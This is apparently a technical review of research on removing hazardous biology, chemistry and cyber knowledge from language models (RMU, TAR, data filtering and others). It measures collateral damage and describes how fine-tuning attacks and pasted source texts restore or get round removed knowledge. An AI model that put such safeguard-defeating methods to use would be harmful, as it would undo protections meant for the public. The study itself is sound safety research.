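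The RMU rows show that ordinary chemistry may be far enough from virology to survive the removal of virology, but they don't show that chemistry is safe to remove. Li and colleagues were worried about the cost of using a forget set about chemistry, which would put introductory chemistry in the position that introductory virology was in when virology was removed. The exam also doesn't test ordinary chemistry. Li and colleagues published no scores for MMLU's college chemistry exam, which would have been a better test of spillover. The rows also show that a model after RMU still has nearly all the chemical weapons knowledge it started with, which matters to a developer who wants to call it safe.

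### Removing chemistry from Llama-3-8B

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement. The team, which shared several members with the WMDP project, removed biology, chemistry and computing knowledge from separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the chemistry results reflect only the removal of chemistry knowledge. The chemistry forget set was a private collection of texts on hazardous chemistry.

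Their main aim was to stop an attacker from restoring the knowledge by further training. The method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), works as follows:

1. Train the model so that its activations on each token of hazardous text move toward a random vector assigned to that token, while ordinary training on harmless text limits the damage.
2. Simulate an attacker by training a temporary copy for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
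3. Measure how uncertain the attacked copy is about the next word in other hazardous passages, and adjust the original model so that a copy attacked in this way would be more uncertain.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise errors on harmless text and any drift in the activations there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 750 rounds.

Steps 3 and 4 together minimise this quantity, where θ stands for the model's weights:

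λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked copy of the model is very uncertain, and E averages over the simulated attacks. For chemistry, λ_TR is 3 and λ_retain is 1.

The table compares TAR with four other methods. Max Entropy trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, and Min Posterior trains it to give the true next word a low probability. "Other subjects" is the average MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the removed field. "After attacks" is the average chemistry score across 24 attacks, most of which train the model for 500 more steps.

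| Method | WMDP chemistry | WMDP chemistry after attacks | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |
| RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| LLMU | 30.1 | 44.3 | 67.0 |
| Max Entropy | 50.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 |
| Min Posterior | 49.5 | 47.5 | 66.8 |

RMU brought the chemistry score close to guessing and lowered the score for other subjects by only 0.6 points. That small drop doesn't show that Li and colleagues' caution was unnecessary, because the score for other subjects leaves out those where the damage would be greatest. Tamirisa and colleagues sensibly excluded them to test whether unrelated abilities had survived. But they give no separate score for college chemistry or high school chemistry, so the experiment doesn't measure the loss in closely related subjects.

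For chemistry, RMU used Wikitext as its retain set, as it had when it reduced Yi-34B's virology score to the level of guessing. TAR used the same retain set for all three fields, a mixture of biology-related text and general instruction-following examples. The researchers did not choose harmless chemistry text for either retain set. If removal affects chemistry as it does virology, both models probably lost a good deal of introductory chemistry.

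There is one indirect sign of this in the WMDP scores. Suppose that a precise method should leave the general knowledge questions alone, and that Llama-3-8B knew them about as well as the rest of the exam. The ideal score after removal would then be:

(127 × 0.478 + 281 × 0.25) / 408 ≈ 0.32

RMU left the model at 27.5%, about 19 correct answers short of that, or roughly twice the chance variation on an exam of this size. TAR was about 15 short and LLMU about 8. RMU probably removed some fundamental science along with the hazardous knowledge. But the evidence is weak, because nobody has published scores for the general knowledge questions alone, and Li and colleagues would presumably say that basic facts about a nerve agent belong in the hazardous exam.

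Max Entropy and Min Posterior did not lower the chemistry score, although Max Entropy lowered the scores in biology (70.5% to 33.2%) and computing (46.4% to 28.7%). This may be because the private forget set covers few of the exam's answers, as *SHRED* estimates is the case in computing, so that only a method that disrupts the whole field, such as RMU, lowers the score. Outsiders can't check this without access to the forget set.

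### The price of lasting removal

After the attacks, RMU's chemistry score was back to 46.0%, within two points of the original. TAR's stayed at the level of guessing, but TAR lowered the model's score in subjects unrelated to chemistry by 11.7 points, more than a quarter of the model's original lead over guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to preserve benign capabilities, although Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off. Two earlier methods that they adapted for comparison did worse. One left the model at 47.8% in the other subjects, and the other left it at 23.3%, about the level of guessing.

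The size of this loss depends partly on the setting λ_TR. In the biology experiment, lowering it from 4 to 1 raised the score in other subjects from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised the WMDP biology score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. The paper did not report the same comparison for chemistry.

Some of the general damage may be repairable. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the TAR chemistry model further on economics texts, and its accuracy on two MMLU economics exams rose from 58.6% to 62.8%. Its WMDP chemistry score stayed close to what guessing would give. Part of the economics gain may be new learning rather than repair.

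Tamirisa and colleagues warn that anyone who retrains a TAR model has to keep hazardous text out of the training data, or the resulting model may perform poorly. An economics department could do this easily, but a drug company that trains on its own papers about toxic compounds might not be able to, and it would discover the poor performance only after paying for the training. Exam scores taken straight after removal would not show this damage.

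### Removing three fields in turn

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) comes closest to testing what happens when a developer removes chemistry from a model that has already lost hazardous biology and computing. Its method, MRP, leaves the original weights unchanged and deletes a few directions from the activations at selected layers. The researchers removed the three WMDP fields one after another, in three random orders, and gave the model a single score for forgetting and retention combined after each step.

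RMU scored 0.892 after the first field and 0.264 after the third, compared with 0.872 when it removed all three at once. MRP fell from 0.905 to 0.891. Removing the fields one at a time rather than together therefore seems to matter a great deal for RMU. But a combined score can fall either because the model has recovered what it was supposed to lose or because it has lost what it was supposed to keep. In a parallel experiment on school science questions, most of the older methods left the knowledge meant to be kept within about 5% of its original level, and the forgotten material gradually came back.

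MRP's good result is very weak evidence about chemistry, because the retained material was language and social science questions and there was no test of harmless chemistry. MRP also chooses directions that avoid those used by the retained questions, so it protects ordinary chemistry only where it shares directions with those questions. The researchers also trained on WMDP questions, which Li and colleagues deliberately kept out of their forget sets.

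*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tests two methods that leave the model's knowledge in place. One puts instructions in the prompt, and the other uses a filter that asks a model whether a question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. The filter did 10% better than RMU at lowering the WMDP chemistry score, which is unsurprising since Li and colleagues had never aimed RMU at chemistry. The researchers checked harmless questions in biology, virology, computer science and computer security, but not in chemistry. Since the filter's question mentions only biology and computer science, it could plausibly block an ordinary question about reaction rates even though the model still knew the answer.

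### Ordinary chemistry remains untested

None of these experiments gives a score before and after removal for college chemistry, high school chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology or pesticide science. MMLU has no exam in the last three subjects. Its professional medicine exam includes some questions on drug treatment, but a lower score on that exam would be hard to attribute to lost pharmacology knowledge. A useful test would need new questions, for example on how doctors treat insecticide poisoning or why one solvent is more dangerous to breathe than another.

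College chemistry would be much easier to check. Tamirisa and colleagues say they have released their models and code. If the chemistry versions are included, anyone who can run an 8-billion-parameter model could test them on MMLU's 100 college chemistry questions, which would be enough to detect a collapse like the one in virology.

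## Open-ended questions written to find the damage

A model that has lost all its knowledge of virology can still get about a quarter of the questions right on a multiple-choice exam by guessing, but a student who asks it about viruses needs a written answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested unlearned models with harmless open-ended questions, including some they generated specifically to make the models fail. They found far larger losses than the MMLU average shows, although the largest figure depends heavily on how they chose the questions.

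### What counts as a knowledge hole

Ko and colleagues define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model gives a good answer.
3. The unlearned model gives a bad answer.
4. Nothing in the forget set answers the question.

The fourth condition is meant to exclude knowledge that the developer intended to remove. If the forget set explains what COVID-19 is, a question about COVID-19 doesn't count, even a harmless one. This is strict for biology, because the WMDP forget set consists of research papers, which are full of ordinary facts. Li and colleagues want a model to keep general biology, so they would presumably count losing the definition of COVID-19 as damage, but Ko and colleagues exclude such losses.

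### Generating the questions

Ko and colleagues used two sets of questions. For the nearby questions, they took 200 samples from the biology forget set and had a language model write five questions about terms in each, for a total of 1,000. They asked for questions about general, safe knowledge, preferably about terms on the boundary between general biology and expert virology. Their instructions included the example of asking what cytomegalovirus (a common herpesvirus) is. They did not use the unlearned model to choose the questions.

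They found the searched questions by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs that the researchers want. The search worked as follows:

1. A question-writing model, Llama-2-7B, receives a seed question and writes a new one. The seeds were the nearby questions and 800 others on topics from Wikipedia.
2. The unlearned model answers the new question.
3. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, judges the question and answer together. An invalid question earns 0, a valid question that draws gibberish earns 10, and other valid questions earn more the worse the answer is.
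4. The question writer learns from this reward, and the cycle repeats.

The complete reward has several other terms:

R = J(q, r) + λ_ng · N_ng(q) + λ_s · N_s(q) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_en · H(π)

J is the judge's score for question q and answer r. N_ng and N_s are higher for questions that differ from the others in wording and meaning, respectively, which discourages the writer from repeating one successful question. D_KL measures how far the writer π has drifted from a reference version, and H is higher when the writer's output is more varied. The λ values and β set the weight of each term.

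Ko and colleagues kept the questions that earned the full 10 points during the search, 1,627 for RMU. GPT-4o mini then filtered both sets, discarding invalid questions and any that a text in the forget set could help to answer. This left 105 of the 1,000 nearby questions and 359 of the searched ones. The researchers then removed near-duplicates from the searched questions and trimmed the rest to 75.

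### RMU on Zephyr-7B

They put these questions to the original Zephyr-7B and to the RMU version that Li and colleagues released. GPT-4o mini graded each answer from 1 to 10. The table also gives scores on standard tests, including ARC-easy (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Test | Original Zephyr-7B | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby questions, average grade | 7.85 | 4.50 |
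| Nearby questions, answers with the lowest grade | 0% | 45.7% |
| Searched questions, average grade | 7.75 | 1.04 |
| Searched questions, answers with the lowest grade | 0% | 98.7% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-easy | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 | 6.96 |

One of the searched questions asked how virology relates to other sciences, such as molecular biology and medicine. The unlearned model's answer began "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to – the are (human)" and stayed incoherent. The model wrote similar nonsense when asked about the limitations of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance. A public health student might ask either question, and answering them would not help anyone make a weapon.

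On the nearby questions, 48 of the 105 answers received the lowest grade. Given the overall average, the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4, nearly as high as the original model's average. RMU apparently left about half of the answers almost intact and reduced the rest to gibberish.

GPT-4o mini also marked each answer out of 5 for relevance, accuracy, completeness, fluency and consistency. On the nearby questions, all five marks fell from nearly 5 to about 3. A model that had only forgotten some facts would probably lose accuracy but still write good English. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU feeds noise to the later layers whenever a text resembles the forget set, which would explain why fluency fell as much as accuracy.

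A single word may be enough to trigger this. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), researchers made a model forget the Challenger disaster and then asked it ten harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in other senses. After RMU, the model answered all ten with gibberish. Two other methods, JensUn++ and PDU, gave fluent answers to every question, so this damage isn't inevitable. But ten questions is a small test, and a historical event is easier to separate from other knowledge than hazardous biology is.

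Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, also found that multiple-choice scores can miss damage to free-form answers. They compared twelve methods of removing biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their view, MMLU doesn't fully capture the harm done by methods such as NPO, which push a model's predictions away from the original's. In their list of earlier researchers' tests, seven methods had a multiple-choice retention score from a WMDP experiment, but only three of those (RMU, a variant of RMU with adversarial training, and ELM) also had a free-form one.

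### How much the percentages mean

The 98.7% is 74 answers out of 75. Ko and colleagues included each of those questions because the unlearned model had already answered it with gibberish, so grading the answers again mainly confirmed that the failures repeat. It didn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, or even on virology questions. The search for questions ran for 50 rounds of 128 episodes. If each episode produced one question, the question writer tried about 6,400, and a quarter of them drew gibberish. That isn't an ordinary failure rate either, because the writer was learning to cause failures.

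The 45.7% is closer to a real failure rate, because nobody chose the nearby questions for making the model fail. With 105 questions, chance could move it by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The question writer favoured terms on the edge of expert virology, so the model would probably fail less often on ordinary biology questions.

The figure is harder to interpret because the filter removed 895 of the 1,000 nearby questions. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary science in the PubMed papers, which answered many of the questions. The discarded questions were therefore closer to the forget set than the remaining 105, and RMU probably damaged more of the answers to them. A student would notice those failures too. The filter may also have been too lenient, because it seems to have compared each question only with the 200 sampled texts, while Li and colleagues used a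 much larger forget set to make the model. Some of the 105 questions may therefore have answers elsewhere in the forget set, and those questions would fail the fourth condition.

GPT-4o mini guided the search, ran the filter and graded the final answers. Relying on this model matters little for spotting RMU's gibberish, which is easy to recognise, but it matters more for the filter, because deciding whether a research text could answer a question takes some understanding of biology. Ko and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini as graders, but only for the LLMU method on general harmful content, where all three models agreed closely. All three are OpenAI models, and the paper doesn't compare them with human graders.

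Ko and colleagues describe the search as a way to find damage in broad topics unrelated to the removed material, but this needs qualifying for RMU. The search against the RMU model began partly from Wikipedia topics, yet almost all the questions it produced were about virology and related medicine, including how viruses cause disease, vaccine development, diagnostic tests and antiviral treatment. Ko and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that RMU's damage stays within the specialist field. That agrees with the exam results for Zephyr-7B, where virology scores collapsed and college biology scores held up. But the search doesn't prove that other subjects are intact, because a question writer that gets easy rewards from virology questions may rarely test anything else.

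The nearby questions covered more topics, including cancer treatment, genetics, food safety and toxicology. Ko and colleagues don't break down the failures by topic, so it's unclear whether RMU damaged answers about cancer as often as answers about viruses.

### Three methods that removed other content

Ko and colleagues report in their introduction that 75.2% of nearby questions and 98.7% of searched questions drew the lowest grade, but the two numbers come from different experiments. The 98.7% is for RMU and biology. The 75.2% is for gradient ascent, one of three methods they tested for removing general harmful content from another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The forget set was 50 harmful examples about topics such as drug abuse, weapons and banned substances, and the retain set was the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Before removal, the model averaged 7.26 on the nearby questions and scored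 53.5% on MMLU and 6.70 on MT-Bench.

| Method (Mistral-7B, general harmful content) | Nearby questions | Lowest grade | Searched questions | Lowest grade | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 3.45 | 38.5% | 1.13 | 89.4% | 51.2% | 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction matching | 2.26 | 75.2% | 1.13 | 89.4% | 51.6% | 5.49 |
| NPO, retain training | 3.66 | 31.7% | 1.19 | 82.3% | 53.6% | 6.04 |

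These methods damaged everyday knowledge. The searched questions included how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, how to catch a butterfly and how to keep one's teeth healthy. When asked about teeth, the LLMU model replied with a remark about people eating raw fish. Its answers to searched questions averaged 2.69 out of 5 for fluency but 1.07 for relevance, whereas the RMU model scored near the minimum for both. The wider damage can't be attributed to the methods alone, because the model, the forget set and the retain set also differed.

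The researchers stopped training each of the three models only when none of its answers to the 50 harmful requests was harmful any more. They give intermediate results for LLMU:

| LLMU training step | Harmful answers | Nearby questions | Searched questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 1.27 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 | 5.08 |

At step 600, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 requests and had kept nearly all of its quality on nearby questions. Removing those last two harmful answers halved that quality. A developer might accept a 4% failure rate for advice about drugs but probably not for instructions about pathogens, so the stopping rule is defensible. But it means the final figures describe a very aggressive setting.

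The intermediate results also show that the searched questions reveal little about ordinary use. At step 400, the model had lost almost nothing on the nearby questions or MT-Bench and still gave more than half of its harmful answers, yet the search found questions on which it averaged 1.71. Some of these failures might have nothing to do with unlearning. The original model answered the searched questions reasonably well, but Ko and colleagues don't report running the search against an untouched model, so it is hard to say how many failures such a search would find in any 7-billion-parameter model.

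### Filling the holes

An obvious repair is to train the model on the answers it lost. Ko and colleagues tried this only on the LLMU model, so their results concern general harmful content, not biology.

They first trained the finished model on the failures they had found. One version used ordinary training on the questions and answers, and the other trained the model to match the original model's predictions. Then they searched for failures again.

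| LLMU model | Harmful answers | Nearby questions | Searched questions used in repair | Newly searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 3.45 | not given | 1.13 |
| Ordinary training | 10% | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| Matching the original's predictions | 90% | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Training the model to match the original's predictions and ordinary training both fully restored the nearby answers, but the model had trained on those same questions. Matching the original's predictions also brought back 90% of the harmful answers, which amounts to undoing the removal. Ordinary training brought back 10%, and the new search still found many questions that the model couldn't answer. Doshi and Stickland had similarly found that further training restored nearly everything that RMU and LLMU had suppressed in biology.

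The other repair was to add the holes to the retain set and repeat the unlearning from the original model. Ko and colleagues built a new retain set from 600 searched questions, 100 nearby questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. They ran LLMU until the harmful answers disappeared, searched for new holes, replaced the searched questions with the new ones and started again. Over three rounds, the average grade on nearby questions went from 3.45 to 6.15, then 2.45, then 4.66. In each new search, they found questions on which the model averaged about 1.1.

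Even the 600 searched questions in the first new retain set improved only from 1.11 to 2.25. Ko and colleagues call the reappearance of holes an "onion effect". The erratic scores on nearby questions may be partly due to chance. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with different random seeds in another experiment, the average grade on those questions varied by about 2 points either side of 5.2.

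Nobody has shown whether adding holes to the retain set would work for RMU in biology, but earlier evidence is discouraging. The added text would be harmless questions about viruses, and Li and colleagues found that RMU worked worse when the retained text resembled the forget set.

Ko and colleagues suggest predicting which harmless knowledge is at risk before starting the removal. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to do this. The paper checked its approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent, using multiple-choice questions based on three groups of Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, and the groups with larger drops also had larger rises in the model's prediction error on the passages. The test covered one removal method on one model, and the removed material wasn't hazardous, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict the damage to virology.

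### Harmful and harmless questions on the same concept

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) instead pairs each harmful question with a harmless one about the same concept. In one pair, the harmful question asks for a script that steals sensitive user data, and the harmless one asks how to protect such data. The 2,583 pairs cover 68 concepts, the largest of which is cybersecurity, with 302 pairs. The harmful answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-5 wrote the harmless counterparts.

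Kale and Harris excluded inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. Their pairs cover topics such as fraud, disinformation and everyday hacking, so the results are only indirect evidence about the kind of hazardous knowledge in WMDP.

They first trained each model on both halves of the pairs, so that it had definitely learned the harmful answers, and then tried to remove the harmful half while retaining the harmless half. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness or helpfulness. Their main measure is:

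separation = average helpfulness on harmless questions − average harmfulness on harmful questions

A model would score badly if it refused everything or answered everything. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. UNDIAL, the only method new to this section, trains the model to lower the probability of the unwanted words.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
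|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| After training on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers and most of the helpful ones. RMU did best, but achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful half. On Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 models, RMU's separation rose with model size, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

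RMU did little collateral damage here. Helpfulness fell from 0.59 to 0.52 on Llama, a far smaller loss than Ko and colleagues found on nearby questions. The retain set probably explains much of the difference. Kale and Harris's retain set contained the answers to their harmless questions, whereas Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which barely protect knowledge of virology. But after RMU the model was still four times as harmful as the one never trained on the harmful half. This looks like the conflict that led Li and colleagues to give up their biology retain set.

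The original Llama, an ordinary assistant, scored only 0.26 for helpfulness on harmless questions, less than half its score after training on the answers. Either it is surprisingly bad at explaining how to protect data, or the graders partly favored answers in the style of the training set. The researchers checked the graders against people. Agreement was initially poor, at 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but it rose to 0.72 after they rewrote the grading instructions.

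Separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the smallest Qwen model, all four methods did well on anonymity and badly on surveillance. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on that model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. Chemical synthesis was among the three worst in three of the eight combinations of method and model, which weakly suggests that chemistry is hard to separate in this way. Small differences may not be reliable, because the paper mentions averages over three seeds in one place and a single run per setting in another.

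The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* uses pairs from this collection and confines the weight changes to directions that the matched harmless questions barely use. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of harmful questions that the model complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matched harmless questions. On Gemma-3-4B, it fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version that edits the weights directly kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the harmless questions, but this is much easier when most of the hazardous knowledge stays in place. That version took only 2 points off Gemma's WMDP-Cyber score of 41.1% and about 7 points off Granite-4.2-3B's score of 38.4%.

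### Models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same damage in models that take both images and text. The team removed unsafe answers about images, in categories such as weapons and fraud, from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They wrote 800 harmless prompts on everyday topics such as cooking that reused the form of the removed answers, for example a numbered list of steps. After RMU, the average grade on these prompts fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Scores on two of three standard image tests improved or barely changed, but the third, VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about photographs), fell from 39.6 to 31.7, so the standard tests did detect some of the damage.

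The proposed repair, SPAR, shields the most common patterns in the model's activations from the removal and trains the model further on the general form of the answers. On LLaVA, it restored the grade to 7.07, and none of the harmful requests succeeded. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the harmless answers also stayed good, but harmful requests succeeded 80% of the time, up from 17% before any unlearning.

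## Models trained without the hazardous texts

A model that never saw the hazardous texts can separate the two parts of a close-domain loss, the part that follows from missing knowledge and the part due to the unlearning method:

close-domain loss = cost of missing knowledge + excess damage

cost of missing knowledge = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the model never trained on the texts

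excess damage = accuracy of the model never trained on the texts − accuracy of the unlearned model

If a version of Yi-34B trained without the hazardous texts scored 46% on virology, the rough estimate given earlier for a precise method, then about 11 points of RMU's 35-point loss would come from missing knowledge and the other 24 would be excess damage. Checking this would require retraining Yi-34B from scratch without those texts.

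They would also have to decide which texts to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning, and by that distinction the right comparison for hazardous knowledge is a model trained without any text that carries the concept, not only without the forget set. The WMDP forget set for biology has 24,453 papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used those papers to build a filter, and its strictest version removed about 34 million of the 410 million documents in their main training set. If only the 24,453 papers were left out, a model could still learn much of the same biology from the other documents.

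Triantafillou and colleagues add that their definition applies only to concepts that come from a definite set of texts. It doesn't cover very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, which a model learns from all kinds of examples. Some WMDP-Cyber questions test the ability to work out what a program does, which is presumably a similar case.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained a family of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture, with more academic papers and more questions and answers. The researchers wanted the models to lack the expert biology that WMDP tests, and filtered the data as follows:

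1. They had a language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 of the WMDP forget papers and dropped the terms that were common in general biology. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. They flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. For the strong filter, they discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the web text and 9.4% of the later mixture.
4. For the weak filter, they treated the web text in the same way, but in the later mixture they had a classifier check the flagged documents. They discarded those to which it gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous, or 5.0% of the mixture.

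The blocklist flags many harmless documents. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "memory b cells" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When O'Brien and colleagues discarded only the flagged documents that a classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous, they removed 0.94% of the web text instead of 8.42%. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the flagged documents as probably harmless.

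The filtering therefore removed a lot of harmless biology along with the hazardous kind, so any loss the models show in closely related domains probably overstates the effect of removing hazardous knowledge alone. The number of documents that contain the concept is also very uncertain, at about 4 million or 34 million depending on the threshold.

The table gives the main results as percentages. The "robust" WMDP score leaves out 405 biology questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the score "without options", the evaluator gives the model only the question and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for length. Guessing gives 25% on both.

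| Web text filter | Later mixture filter | WMDP biology, robust | WMDP biology, without options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| blocklist | blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| blocklist | blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| blocklist and classifier | blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| blocklist and classifier | blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

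Filtering removed a third to a half of the measurable hazardous knowledge on the robust questions, and most or all of it when the model couldn't see the answer options. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The two largest drops were in models for which O'Brien and colleagues filtered the later mixture with the blocklist alone. This makes sense because that mixture is rich in academic papers, so a crude filter discards more useful science from it.

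The differences in MMLU are small, though, and each row is a single training run. Another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model at 45.7% on MMLU, 0.8 points higher than in this one. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage of fiction, the five models scored between 47% and 54%, and the unfiltered model scored lowest. Removing virology texts can't plausibly make a model better at this task, so these scores must vary considerably for reasons unrelated to the filter.

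O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology by combining MMLU's high school and college biology exams into one score. They excluded virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP, from both this score and the average for the other 53 subjects. They therefore report no separate result for introductory virology, where unlearning does the most damage. The 53 "non-biology" subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge and both medicine exams, so any medical loss is averaged with law and history. The researchers conclude that filtering caused no apparent net loss of non-biology abilities, which is a narrower claim than saying it left harmless biology and medicine intact.

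The virology score would be easy to get, since O'Brien and colleagues have released the filtered and unfiltered models. It would still be a weak test, because a model that scores 45% on MMLU probably has little virology knowledge to lose, and the exam has too few questions to show a loss of a few points.

### What an ignorant model scores on WMDP

The filtered models' scores suggest that 25% is too low a target for WMDP's biology questions, as it is for the computing questions. On all the biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered model 39.9% and the weakly filtered model 41.2%.

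Some hazardous knowledge probably got past the filters, but the design of the exam explains part of these scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger models that saw the options but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A model can therefore know very little about dangerous biology and still score around 40% by picking up clues in the wording. The filtered models scored near 25% without the options, which supports this explanation.

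The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer exam questions during training. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained roughly 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them remained.

RMU usually lowers Zephyr-7B's biology score to between 28% and 31%. If a model that had never seen the hazardous texts would score closer to 40%, RMU has removed more than hazardous knowledge, and has probably also damaged the model's ability to eliminate wrong options and reason from general biology. This is a failure by Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. The 40% figure doesn't carry over exactly, since Zephyr-7B is stronger than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained and may use the clues differently.

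### Filtering and unlearning on the same model

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to remove the knowledge from their unfiltered model after training, using circuit breaking. This method, which is closely related to RMU, trains small additions to the weights at six layers. On hazardous text, the additions push the model's activations at right angles to their original direction, and on harmless text they keep the activations in place. The researchers also tested a version with latent adversarial training.

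They describe filtering and circuit breaking as having "similarly minor effects on general capabilities", in a chart that includes the two harmless biology exams. Circuit breaking lowered the hazardous score more when the model could see the answer options, and filtering lowered it more when the model couldn't. Because the side effects were similar, circuit breaking did less collateral damage per unit of hazardous knowledge removed on the first form of the exam and filtering did less on the second, so neither has a clear advantage on these tests.

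A bigger difference appeared when the prompt included relevant text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set, then asked each question with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model, but the models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer.

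Filtering leaves a model that knows little about the subject but can still understand texts about it, while circuit breaking also damages that ability. This makes filtering weaker against misuse, because an attacker can paste in a paper or connect the model to a search engine. But the same ability determines whether the model can help a graduate student with a paper on gene therapy. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private could give only trusted users access to a library of dual-use texts. Their test questions were all about biological threats, so how well these models understand harmless virology texts is still unmeasured.

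Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia text, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge didn't change. So a hospital could train a filtered model further on its own documents with less risk of restoring hazardous knowledge, at least if those documents didn't contain it.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents throws away every harmless sentence in a document it rejects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing only the offending words does less damage. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and treated biology as the neighbour to keep. The procedure was:

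1. Take an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks its activations down into thousands of features that people can describe in words. About 600 of the features were medical.
2. Label a token as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. Then extend the label to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that whole phrases are covered.
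3. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and use it to label the entire training set.
4. Train the new model either without learning to predict the medical tokens, though it still reads them (loss masking), or with a placeholder in their place (removal).

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million parameters and filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. They measured how badly each model predicted medical papers and biology papers. For the same damage to medicine, the models with token filtering predicted biology better than those with document filtering. Part of the loss that document filtering causes in closely related domains is therefore due to removing text too coarsely.

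At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical tests, one using Indian entrance exam questions and the other US licensing exam questions. On MMLU, the models trained with token filtering did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Document filtering had about the same effect on the subjects meant to be kept but removed less medical knowledge on two of the three medical tests, so token filtering did less damage to other subjects for the amount of medical knowledge it removed.

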